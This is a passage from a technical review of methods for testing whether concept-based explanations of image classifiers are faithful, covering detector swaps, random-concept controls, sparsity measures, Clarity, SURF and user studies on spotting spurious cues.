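Bader and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated images of birds with one unusual attribute. They could use only the species that the image generator drew reliably, about a sixth of those in CUB. For each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, they generated 500 images and kept at most 50. After people checked these further, about half the combinations remained, leaving about one in twenty of the generated images. Some rejected images lacked the attribute, and others had changed in the wrong place. Colours were the easiest to alter and patterns the hardest.

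The result is a strong test of detectors, but the pictures are new and have no unaltered versions to compare them with. If a detector misses a yellow crown, we know that it failed, but not how much its score would have changed if only the crown had been different.

Editing an existing photograph gives a more closely matched pair of images, but image editors leave traces. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which an image editor is instructed to redraw a picture while preserving its content. In the examples given, the redrawn pictures still differ detectably from the originals. By running this control first, an analyst could measure how much the scores move when nothing of interest has changed.

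*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks each edit by outlining the object it concerns. An edit passes only if enough changes inside the outline and little changes outside it, judged by colour, edges and local structure. This removes clumsy edits, but Raman and colleagues found that small changes outside the relevant region can reverse a concept score, so an edit that passes might still change a score for the wrong reason.

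### Exchanging detectors and heads

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a test that needs neither edited images nor the correct rule that an oracle head requires. They train several CBMs on the same concept list from different random seeds, then connect the detector of one to the head of another. With detector b and head a, the exchanged model is

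h(x) = f_a(g_b(x)),

and the *swap drop* is the accuracy of model a with its own detector minus its accuracy with detector b. If "red" means the same thing in both models, head a should be able to use either detector. If one model has stored redness under "red" and the other has stored it under "square", each will work with its own parts and fail with the other's.

The CUB experiment used five jointly trained CBMs. Pairing each model's concept detector with each model's head gave five original pairings and twenty exchanged ones. Accuracy averaged 70.7% for the original pairings and 70.2% for the exchanged ones, a drop of 0.49 points. The exchange exposed one detector that was weaker than the rest, but it was about equally weak with all five heads, so the exchange revealed no incompatibility between detectors and heads.

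They also tested the models on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, with five classes and ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position. Here they varied the weight λ on the concept loss.

| Weight λ | Own detector | Exchanged detector | Agreement with true concepts | Head given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
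| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

With the lowest weight, the models classified almost perfectly with their own detectors, but with exchanged ones they did no better than the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. Results varied widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain that each model learns its own arrangement of the scores, and a few pairs match by chance.

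The CUB models all used λ = 1, whereas Koh and colleagues used 0.01 on the bird data (the two losses may not be on the same scale). The small drop therefore applies to well-supervised models and gives little indication of how weaker supervision would affect a bird model.

### Detectors that share a cue

The exchange test passes whenever two detectors give similar scores, regardless of what in the images produces those scores. It is therefore too weak to support Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's conclusion that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

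Suppose black-winged birds always appear against blue sky in the training data. Two detectors could both learn to raise their "black wing" score when they detect blue sky. Their scores would agree with each other and with the labels, and exchanging the detectors would give a swap drop of zero. The drop could stay at zero even on new photographs with other backgrounds, because both detectors would fail on the same images. The researchers mention that a detector can rely on the background instead of the wings even when it is trained on concept labels.

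Their five bird models could easily have learned the same cue. They differed in random seed, but they were trained on the same photographs and species-level labels, and their detectors all started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. On average, two of the models gave the same yes-or-no answer for 95.7% of concepts. One would expect this agreement if all five infer attributes from the species, as Bader and colleagues' results with altered birds suggest such detectors do.

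A more demanding version of the test would use a second detector trained on data in which the suspected cue does not hold. If the first model's head is more accurate on photographs with unusual backgrounds when it uses this detector instead of its own, that would suggest its own detector relies on the cue. This version requires a second labelled dataset and some idea of what the cue might be.

Disagreement between the detectors can still warn that the model may have misclassified a particular photograph. For one groove-billed ani, the five detectors' probabilities for grey legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Across the test set, the model more often misclassified photographs whose labels were more uncertain when detectors were exchanged. A cue that all five detectors share would not cause this disagreement.

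### Training with several heads

To stop a detector and its head from developing a private code, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train one detector with five heads at once. The training objective averages the label loss over the heads and adds the usual concept loss:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/R) Σᵣ L_Y(fᵣ(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) ],

where N is the number of images and R the number of heads. An encoding that helps only one head now earns little. But linear heads that receive the same scores would converge on the same solution, and five identical heads are no better than one. Each head therefore receives the scores with a different random fifth of them set to zero, which also prevents it from depending on any single score.

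A second stage discourages the heads from relying on badly detected concepts. It measures each concept's accuracy rₖ on validation images, balanced between present and absent cases, and the disagreement Uᵢₖ between separately trained detectors about concept k in image i. It then adds a penalty proportional to

(1 − rₖ + βUᵢₖ) × |∂L_Y/∂ĉᵢₖ|,

averaged over images and heads and summed over concepts. The constant β sets how much disagreement counts. The second factor is the sensitivity of the label loss to that score, so the penalty is large when a prediction depends heavily on an unreliable concept.

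On the shapes task with λ = 0.1, using several heads raised exchanged accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, and the second stage raised it to 50.5%. Agreement with the true concepts improved only from 56.6% to about 62%, so most of the problem remained. Raising λ to 1 eliminated the problem, so better concept supervision is the obvious first choice where good labels exist. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez designed their method partly for cases where labels are too noisy to enforce strictly.

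On CUB, where exchanging parts already caused almost no loss, using several heads raised species accuracy from 70.7% to 71.4%, and the second stage lowered it to 69.2%. Neither stage addresses a cue that the heads share. If blue sky predicts black wings throughout the training data, it is useful to all five heads, and if the validation images have the same correlation, the sky-based score gets a high reliability rating.

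## Testing explanations against random concepts and simple surrogates

Another control replaces the model's concepts with meaningless ones. A researcher replaces the vector for each concept, such as "black wing", with a random direction in the network's activations, then trains a new label head on the resulting scores. If this model identifies birds as well as the original did, the original's accuracy is no evidence that its "black wing" score has anything to do with wings. The score might still measure black wings accurately, but showing that requires other evidence.

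### Recovering activations from random scores

Random concepts can work well because enough of them preserve all the information in a network's activations. Suppose a frozen network describes a photograph with two activations, (3, 1), and the random directions are (1, 2) and (−1, 1). The score along a direction is the sum of the products of matching entries, so the two scores are

1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and −1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = −2.

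The scores (5, −2) give two equations for the activations, a₁ + 2a₂ = 5 and −a₁ + a₂ = −2. Adding them gives 3a₂ = 3, so a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 3.

A trained head does not have to solve these equations explicitly. If the network's own classifier computed its output for "crow" as 2a₁ − a₂, then

⅓ × (first score) − 5⁄3 × (second score)

equals 2a₁ − a₂ for every image, and ordinary training can find these two weights. For this photograph, both formulas give 5. If someone had named the two scores "black wing" and "red belly", the black wing would appear to contribute 5⁄3 to the answer and the absence of a red belly 10⁄3. The arithmetic would be exact, but the names would mean nothing.

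Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version for linear heads. Suppose the network has d activations and its classifier computes a class's output as w·a + b. With k random concepts, the best linear head matches this output with an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. With half as many random concepts as activations, the bound is half of what it would be with none.

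Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer concepts may be enough, because a network's activations tend to vary in far fewer than d independent ways. Their proof makes three assumptions. The activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that a = Uz for a fixed matrix U and m numbers z. The network's own classifier is linear up to the final softmax, the function that turns class outputs into probabilities. The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P contains at least m random directions and σ is a function that can be inverted. The activations are then

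a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c),

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here solves for m unknowns from m or more equations. A head that computes this and applies the original classifier gives exactly the original predictions. If 512 activations vary in only 50 independent ways, 50 random concepts are enough.

The assumption of a flat subspace is strong, since studies of real networks suggest that activations lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a known theorem about random projections, which guarantees only that distances between activations stay roughly the same. The number of concepts required grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. Recovering the activations may then take a more flexible head than the linear one that most CBMs use. A linear head also cannot undo σ if σ is nonlinear. The proof therefore shows that a suitable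 head exists, but experiments are needed to show whether a typical CBM would learn one.

### Random concepts on CIFAR-100

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran the control on CIFAR-100 with a frozen CLIP network. They drew random directions, scaled each to length one, and trained only a linear head, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. For comparison, they built post-hoc CBMs with concepts from Broden, from a language model and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.

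As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. A linear decoder also reconstructed the original activations more closely, as expected from the recovery argument. Accuracy with the named concepts was only slightly higher than with an equal number of random ones. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, CUB and Elements, where trained heads had also classified almost perfectly from badly learned concepts.

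With long concept lists, comparing accuracy against random concepts does little to distinguish good detectors from bad ones. Even perfect detectors could produce the same accuracy as random concepts, since neither kind of model can do much better than the network it is built on. Matching accuracy therefore does not show that the named concepts are as meaningless as the random ones.

### Limiting the number of concepts

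Random concepts need large numbers to work, so a limit on how many the head can use should hurt them more than meaningful ones. Srivastava and colleagues propose the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}.

Here C is the number of classes and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. They penalise the head's weights until few remain, then remove the smallest to reach the target NEC exactly. They recommend an NEC of 5, which leaves few enough concepts for a user to read through easily. The table gives accuracy (%) at that limit.

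| Dataset and frozen network | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

With CLIP, VLG-CBM beat the random directions by 21 to 42 points. With ResNet-18 on CUB, it led by only seven points, and the random directions beat the label-free CBM by fifteen. The ResNet-18 had probably learned to recognise the same 200 species, so its activations would separate them well along almost any set of directions. There are also about 290 billion ways to choose five of the 512 random directions, so a limit of five concepts per class still leaves plenty of room to find a useful combination.

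The gap also shrinks as the limit rises. Across six limits from 5 to 30, the random directions averaged 73.4% on CUB with ResNet-18, compared with 75.8% for VLG-CBM.

The limit is also meant to make short explanations complete. Many CBMs show a user only the five largest contributions, although hundreds of others may affect the answer. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. The label-free CBM changed its answer on 49% of photographs, LaBo on 81%, and VLG-CBM, whose head they had trained at an NEC of 5, on 0.12%. A list of the top five concepts can therefore be a poor account of a head that uses many more, even if every concept on the list is accurate.

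NEC counts weights, which makes it restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most fifteen concepts in the whole model, even if the images within a class vary a lot. De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts separately for each image. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. Their *number of contributing concepts* (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts that together supply a chosen share of the total contribution (they use 95%), averaged over images and classes.

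Suppose five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to "crow". The first three add up to 9.5 out of 10, so the NCC is 3, while all five count toward the NEC. On skin lesions, with seven classes, their model used 47 concepts and reached 72.8% accuracy at an NCC of 5, compared with 29 concepts and 69.4% at an NEC of 5.

### Random words instead of random directions

De Santis and colleagues also used a control closer to the method under test. They kept each method's procedure and number of concepts on CUB but replaced the concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza". The usual labelling model then searched the photographs for these phrases, and training continued as normal.

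With either random phrases or real concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck at an NCC of only about 1.5. This happens because VLG-CBM's concept labels depend on the image's class. If the random phrase "bird pizza" belongs to one species, every positive label for it comes from that species, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species.

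This changes how to interpret VLG-CBM's lead in the earlier table. VLG-CBM has an advantage, whatever its concepts are called, because its labels depend on the class, and the random directions had no such labels. Srivastava and colleagues take accuracy at an NEC of 5 as a sign of useful semantic information, but on CUB the method is about as accurate with random words as with real ones. A control needs to change the meaning of the concepts while keeping the rest of the method the same.

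When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in all the photographs, VLG-CBM's accuracy fell with both real and random concepts, though it was slightly higher with real ones under tight limits. The gap was clearer for their own *mechanistic CBM*, which takes its concepts from features of the trained network. Real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about the same accuracy from 10 upwards.

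Even this gap may come partly from reference images rather than the words. De Santis and colleagues usually gave the labelling model these images, but left them out for the random words so as not to reveal the original concept. In a separate test, such images raised the labelling model's agreement with CUB's human annotations from 65.9% to 69.5%, so they probably improved the labels for the real concepts here too.

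They acknowledge that models with random words remain far more accurate than chance, so limiting the NCC does not eliminate leakage. A short explanation can also be meaningless. In one of their examples, a CLIP-based CBM correctly identifies a melanoma, but two concepts, "magnesium" and "ted", account for almost the whole contribution.

### Clarity

Counting concepts would not reveal that "magnesium" is absent from a picture of a mole. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, add a check against human concept labels. A concept counts as active on an image if its value passes a threshold. *Sparsity* (S) is the share of concepts that are inactive, *precision* (P) is the share of active concepts that are really present, and A is task accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

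Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A),

which stays low if any of the three is low. The threshold is the one that gives the highest Clarity. The table shows results on CUB with its 312 attributes. In the first two models, a trained filter selects a few concepts for each photograph.

| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised detector with filter | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
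| CLIP scores with filter | 76.4% | 95.6% | 18.3% | 0.38 |
| Standard CBM | 61.7% | 93.6% | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 96.2% | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 83.2% | 10.9% | 0.25 |

The first two models have almost the same accuracy and sparsity, so neither accuracy nor a limit on the number of concepts would have distinguished them. But more than half of the first model's active concepts are present, compared with fewer than a fifth of the second's.

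Panousis and Marcos do not test random concepts, but one of their other results shows roughly how these would score. When they lowered the standard CBM's threshold until 96% of the concepts were active, precision was 10.6%. This is close to the share of attributes present in an average photograph, so it is also the precision to expect from concepts chosen without regard to the image. The post-hoc CBM's 10.9% is barely better. A model with that chance precision, but with the accuracy and sparsity of the best model in the table, would have a Clarity of 0.25. That is the same as the post-hoc CBM's, so a score of 0.25 is best read as the floor for an accurate model with meaningless concepts. (The post-hoc and label-free CBMs may be at a disadvantage here, since their designers intended them for much larger concept lists.)

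Clarity separates real concepts from random ones better than limiting the number of concepts does, but only when each image has concept labels, and post-hoc and label-free CBMs rarely have them. A detector that infers attributes from the species can still have high precision.

Because Clarity includes task accuracy, it measures general quality more than faithfulness, and a faithful explanation of a bad classifier would score poorly. Panousis and Marcos support the measure with a study of 50 people, who judged from the active concepts alone whether a model had classified an image correctly. Across eight models, average trust correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone, a difference too small to favour Clarity with so few models. The correlation between trust and actual accuracy was −0.47, which is not statistically significant but gives no reason to think that people trusted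 the more accurate models. The study therefore shows that people find high-Clarity explanations convincing, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Surrogates for ordinary networks

Most networks have no concept layer, so a concept-based explanation has to be built separately. Several methods search a trained network's activations for a few directions per class, illustrate each with example images, and score its importance. The network did not compute its answer from this list of directions and scores, so someone has to check whether the list leads to the same answer.

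Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, do this with a *surrogate*, a formula that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. If φ(x) is the network's output for an image, E(x) the explanation and s the surrogate, unfaithfulness is the average over images of

d(φ(x), s(E(x))),

where d measures the distance between two outputs. A CBM with a linear head has a gap of zero if the explanation includes every score and weight, because the explanation is then the model's own calculation. This holds whatever the scores are called.

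A powerful surrogate could recover the answer from scores that mean nothing to a reader, as a trained head does with random directions. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be as simple as possible because it represents the calculation a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the answer. They also require it to use every part of the explanation, including the importances, and they measure errors on all classes instead of only the predicted one.

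### Deleting concepts

Many researchers have instead tested explanations by deleting concepts in order of importance and measuring how quickly the network's accuracy falls. They take a steep fall as a sign that the concepts ranked as important do matter to the network. Some delete a concept by greying out or filling in the relevant pixels, while others set its value or the related weights to zero.

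Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections to deleting concepts. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. If a "water" score ranges from 2 to 6 on real photographs, setting it to 0 does not represent a photograph without water, and may disturb other concepts too. The second is that deletion can produce activations unlike any the network has for real images. The network's output may then be unrelated to how it normally works, so a steep fall in accuracy may only show that the activations were unrealistic. Earlier research on input features found that a model's designer can exploit this by changing how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs to hide which features it uses on real ones.

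These objections apply most strongly to tests that count a large effect as success. A small effect can be more informative. When Huang and colleagues removed a bird's head, the "grey forehead" score barely changed, and the oddness of the edited image could not easily explain why. Deletion is therefore better for exposing a detector that ignores the right region than for ranking explanations by the size of the effect they predict.

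### The SURF measure

Kumar and Ahuja call their alternative Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). It multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds the results. For class i with K concepts,

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ(h),

where h is the network's final activations, pᵢₖ(h) the score of concept k and αᵢₖ its importance. Nothing in this formula needs training.

The network's last layer has the same form, apart from a constant. Suppose its weights for "crow" are (3, 4) and the activations are again (3, 1), so the output is 9 + 4 = 13. The weights have length 5 and point in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The score along that direction is 2.6, and multiplying it by an importance of 5 gives 13. One direction per class, taken from the network's own weights, is therefore a perfect explanation by this measure. But it is useless to most readers, since it amounts to saying that the bird is a crow because it scores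 high on the crow direction. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF with a separate test of whether people understand the concepts.

SURF has two error measures. The first is the average absolute difference between the raw class outputs of the network, yᵢ, and those of the surrogate:

(1/NC) Σₓ Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|,

for N images and C classes. The second converts both sets of outputs to probabilities, pᵢ and p̂ᵢ, and measures how much probability the surrogate puts on the wrong classes:

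(1/2N) Σₓ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|.

If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the misplaced probability is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, even though the network and the surrogate favour the same class. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because raw outputs have no fixed scale and differ between networks, while large errors on unlikely classes can barely change the probabilities.

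### Checking the measures with random explanations

Since the true faithfulness of an explanation is usually unknown, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance, for a network that classified photographs of objects from the Caltech-101 dataset. The perfect explanation used the directions and importances from the network's last layer. The partly random one kept the directions but drew the importances at random, and the fully random one drew both at random.

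They compared SURF with measures from two earlier explanation methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. Both methods use surrogates that try to rebuild the network's activations from the concept scores and then run the last layer on the result. ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. The table shows how often each surrogate's top class matched the network's, and how much probability SURF misplaced.

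| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF | SURF, misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Fully random | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure ranked the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. A trained surrogate can learn its own mapping from random scores to the right class, as a label head can. This may explain the random explanation's 97.6%, but not why the perfect explanation did so badly. The result also depended on how Kumar and Ahuja trained the surrogate. When they trained it to match raw outputs instead of classes, agreement was about 6% for all three explanations, so the measure did not distinguish between them.

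ICE's measure detected the fully random explanation but gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances, because its surrogate never uses the importances. A user who relied on them to see which concept mattered most would have been misled.

SURF was guaranteed to give the perfect explanation a perfect score because its surrogate has the same form as the layer it approximates. The second row is more informative, since random importances hardly affected agreement on the top class but misplaced 0.862 of the probability. Agreement on the top class is therefore a weak test even with a simple surrogate.

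### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods for finding concepts, with five concepts per class. ICE and CRAFT split the activations into parts that add up without cancelling. CDISCO finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and ConceptSHAP trains its concepts to preserve the network's accuracy. MCD represents each concept by several directions, and HU-MCD adds a tool that first divides the image into objects. The seventh is a sparse autoencoder. The rank correlation in the last column compares the surrogate's ranking of all the classes with the network's, and equals 1 when the two rankings are identical.

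| Method | Agreement on top class | Misplaced probability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |

The sparse autoencoder did best, agreeing with the network on the top class 99.2% of the time, but it still misplaced 0.195 of the probability. Five of the seven methods agreed on the top class at least 90% of the time, yet they misplaced from about 0.2 to 0.9 of the probability.

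Some of this error may come only from the scale of the importances. Suppose a network gives one of 100 classes an output of 8 and the rest 0, so the top class has a probability of about 0.97. If an explanation's importances are all half the right size, the top output falls to 4 and its probability to about 0.36. The surrogate then misplaces 0.61 of the probability, although the order of the classes is unchanged. If a method's importances are meant only as a ranking, their size is arguably not part of the explanation, and SURF would penalise the method for an error it did not make. However, scaling all the outputs equally would leave the rank correlation at 1, and the highest in the table is 0.366. The explanations therefore reproduce little of how the network orders the less likely classes.

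Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the errors. First, most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, but the surrogate must apply them to every image. A direction found among photographs of pianos may behave unpredictably on a photograph of a crab. Second, most of the methods are not designed to reproduce the network's outputs. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can reproduce them in principle, but only by adding a residual that has no interpretation and cannot appear in the explanation.

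The ranking also depends on the task. For a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD had a smaller error in the raw outputs than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 versus 3.16). For a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, while CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years.

Using more concepts did not always improve the explanations. As Kumar and Ahuja allowed more concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. The other four methods improved little or got worse on at least one measure. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although it had outperformed MCD more generally in a deletion test in the paper that introduced it.

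SURF applies only to the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum. The steps after an earlier layer are not linear, so we shouldn't expect a sum of concept contributions to match the output, even for a good explanation. SURF also doesn't test anything the network does between the pixels and its last activations. If example images lead a reader to call a direction "webbed feet" when it responds to the water around them, SURF gives it the same score as if it responded to the feet.

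## Whether explanations help people find a spurious cue they do not expect

Suppose most x-rays of badly arthritic knees in a training set came from one hospital, which prints a tag in the corner of each image. A radiologist who suspects the model relies on the tag can paste it onto other x-rays and see whether the predicted grade changes. Finding the problem is harder if she has never thought about the tag, because she first has to notice from the explanations that something is wrong.

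A concept list can make an unexpected cue harder to find, because an explanation can mention only what is on the list. If a CBM with the ten knee concepts has learned to use the tag, its detector might raise the "bone spur" score whenever the tag is present. The explanation then reads "bone spurs, so severe arthritis", as it would for a model that ignores the tag. The only visible sign is a wrong score on an x-ray with a tag and no spurs. High test accuracy doesn't rule out the problem, because test images often share the cue (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

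### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared the two tasks using networks they had trained to rely on a cue. The networks estimated bone age from hand x-rays, graded arthritis from knee x-rays or identified dog breeds. In each dataset, the researchers tied one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

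To confirm that a network relied on cue c, they took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the linked class j, and added the cue. The *spurious score* is the share of these images that switched to class j:

P(f(x with c) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then tested saliency maps, TCAV and training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced the network's performance on a given image. They used three measures. The first, for known cues, compares a spurious network's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that points only to the cue. The second, for unknown cues, compares the explanations of spurious and normal networks on images without the cue. If these look alike, someone who sees only such images cannot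 tell from the explanations that a network is spurious. The third checks for false alarms by comparing the two networks' explanations of images that contain the cue.

The saliency maps for the tag on hand x-rays had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with the ideal map, where 1 means identical, but the maps for the blur scored at most 0.21. Saliency maps also highlighted the tag even for normal networks that did not use it.

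On x-rays without the tag, the maps from spurious and normal networks differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four saliency methods. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not alert a user. Their conclusion is reasonable, because an engineer usually has one network and no normal version to compare it with, and an unusual map of a hand would not suggest that the network relies on a hospital tag.

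The researchers applied TCAV to the hand x-rays using six clinical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. When they also tested the cue as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. With the clinical concepts alone, a statistical test did not distinguish spurious networks from normal ones. TCAV tests each concept separately, and the user chooses which ones to test.

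An algorithm could propose the concepts instead. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, a method that cuts images into pieces and groups similar pieces into concepts. The segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Warned and unwarned users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

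| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. But explanations seem to have raised some doubt even without a warning. Unwarned people who saw saliency maps or TCAV gave the spurious model a 3 and the normal one a 4, whereas those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The warning also had a downside, since warned people who saw TCAV or no explanation gave the normal model a 3 instead of a 4.

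Whether someone recommends a model is only an indirect measure of whether they have noticed a cue. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Sixt and colleagues therefore asked participants directly which attributes mattered to a model. The images showed two kinds of abstract animal, built from blocks, that differed in leg position. When the legs were ambiguous, the animal's colour also helped predict the class, and the network learned to use it.

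Each participant saw one type of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant. One group saw a plain grid of images sorted by the network's output and got 81% of the answers right. A second group saw images altered to change the output and got 85% right. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as example images with highlighted regions, and got 32% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. For colour alone, the three groups scored 59%, 82% and 32%.

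The highlights often covered the whole animal, so they could not separate its colour from its shape. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output. A named concept such as "red body" would avoid the first problem, so the result provides little evidence about CBMs with good labels. However, the researchers told participants which five attributes to consider, which made the task easier than finding a cue that nobody has named.

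People rate a system lower when its explanation openly shows an irrelevant cue. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people the decisions of a simulated system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five image snippets representing a concept. Participants rated the system 62.8 out of 100 on average when the snippets matched the scene, and 31.9 when the snippets shared only a surface feature with it, such as red clothing. Ratings fell sharply even when participants agreed with the decision.

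Yet when Müller asked what the irrelevant concepts showed, only 42% of the answers mentioned a surface feature. Some people wrote "person". They could tell that the explanation was poor without identifying the cue. They were also fairly tolerant of a wrong action, such as standing instead of walking, which they rated about the same as a mixture of actions (56.6 and 54.8).

### Wrong concept scores as a warning

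When a CBM relies on a cue that is not on its list of concepts, users have to notice the wrong scores it causes. In studies by Bogani and colleagues, people who could edit the scores left most of the wrong ones unchanged. The studies compared four levels of support: no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, and the answer with concepts that people could edit. Each person classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two.

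| Support | Emails, accuracy | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over showing the answer alone. It did help with emails the model misclassified, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, versus 55% for those who saw only the answer.

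The bird study is less encouraging. When the model was right, people's accuracy rose from 74% without help to 90% with fixed concepts. Judging from these figures and the overall averages, when the model was wrong, people with fixed concepts were right only about half the time, compared with roughly 70% for people working alone. Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences between conditions on these items, so the gap is not firm evidence of over-trust. People who could edit the concepts were right about 60% of the time, or 65% excluding those who never edited any.

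A wrong score can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject correct answers more often when more of the displayed concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them showed no such tendency. The effect was small and uncertain, but it suggests that users may treat a detector's mistake as a reason to doubt the whole model, without learning what caused the mistake.

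Bogani and colleagues made errors easier to spot in the bird study by choosing photographs in which all six concepts were visible. They removed senders' addresses from the emails because a suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud but was not on the concept list. The studies therefore tested whether people notice wrong values for listed concepts, not whether they can discover an unlisted cue.

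Expertise may not prevent over-trust. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 dermatology doctors and trainees to diagnose ten skin images with a CBM that was right about seven of them. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time on images where they edited no concepts. Furby and colleagues consider this over-trust because it exceeds the model's 70% accuracy.

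High agreement alone doesn't show that the model led doctors into error, since a difficult image can mislead a doctor and a model independently. The doctors were right 78% of the time, and the averages imply that they shared roughly half of the model's errors. Without a group of doctors who worked unaided, we can't know how many of those shared errors the model caused. Doctors agreed with the model's first answer less often, 66% of the time, on images where they edited concepts, but they may have edited because they already disagreed.

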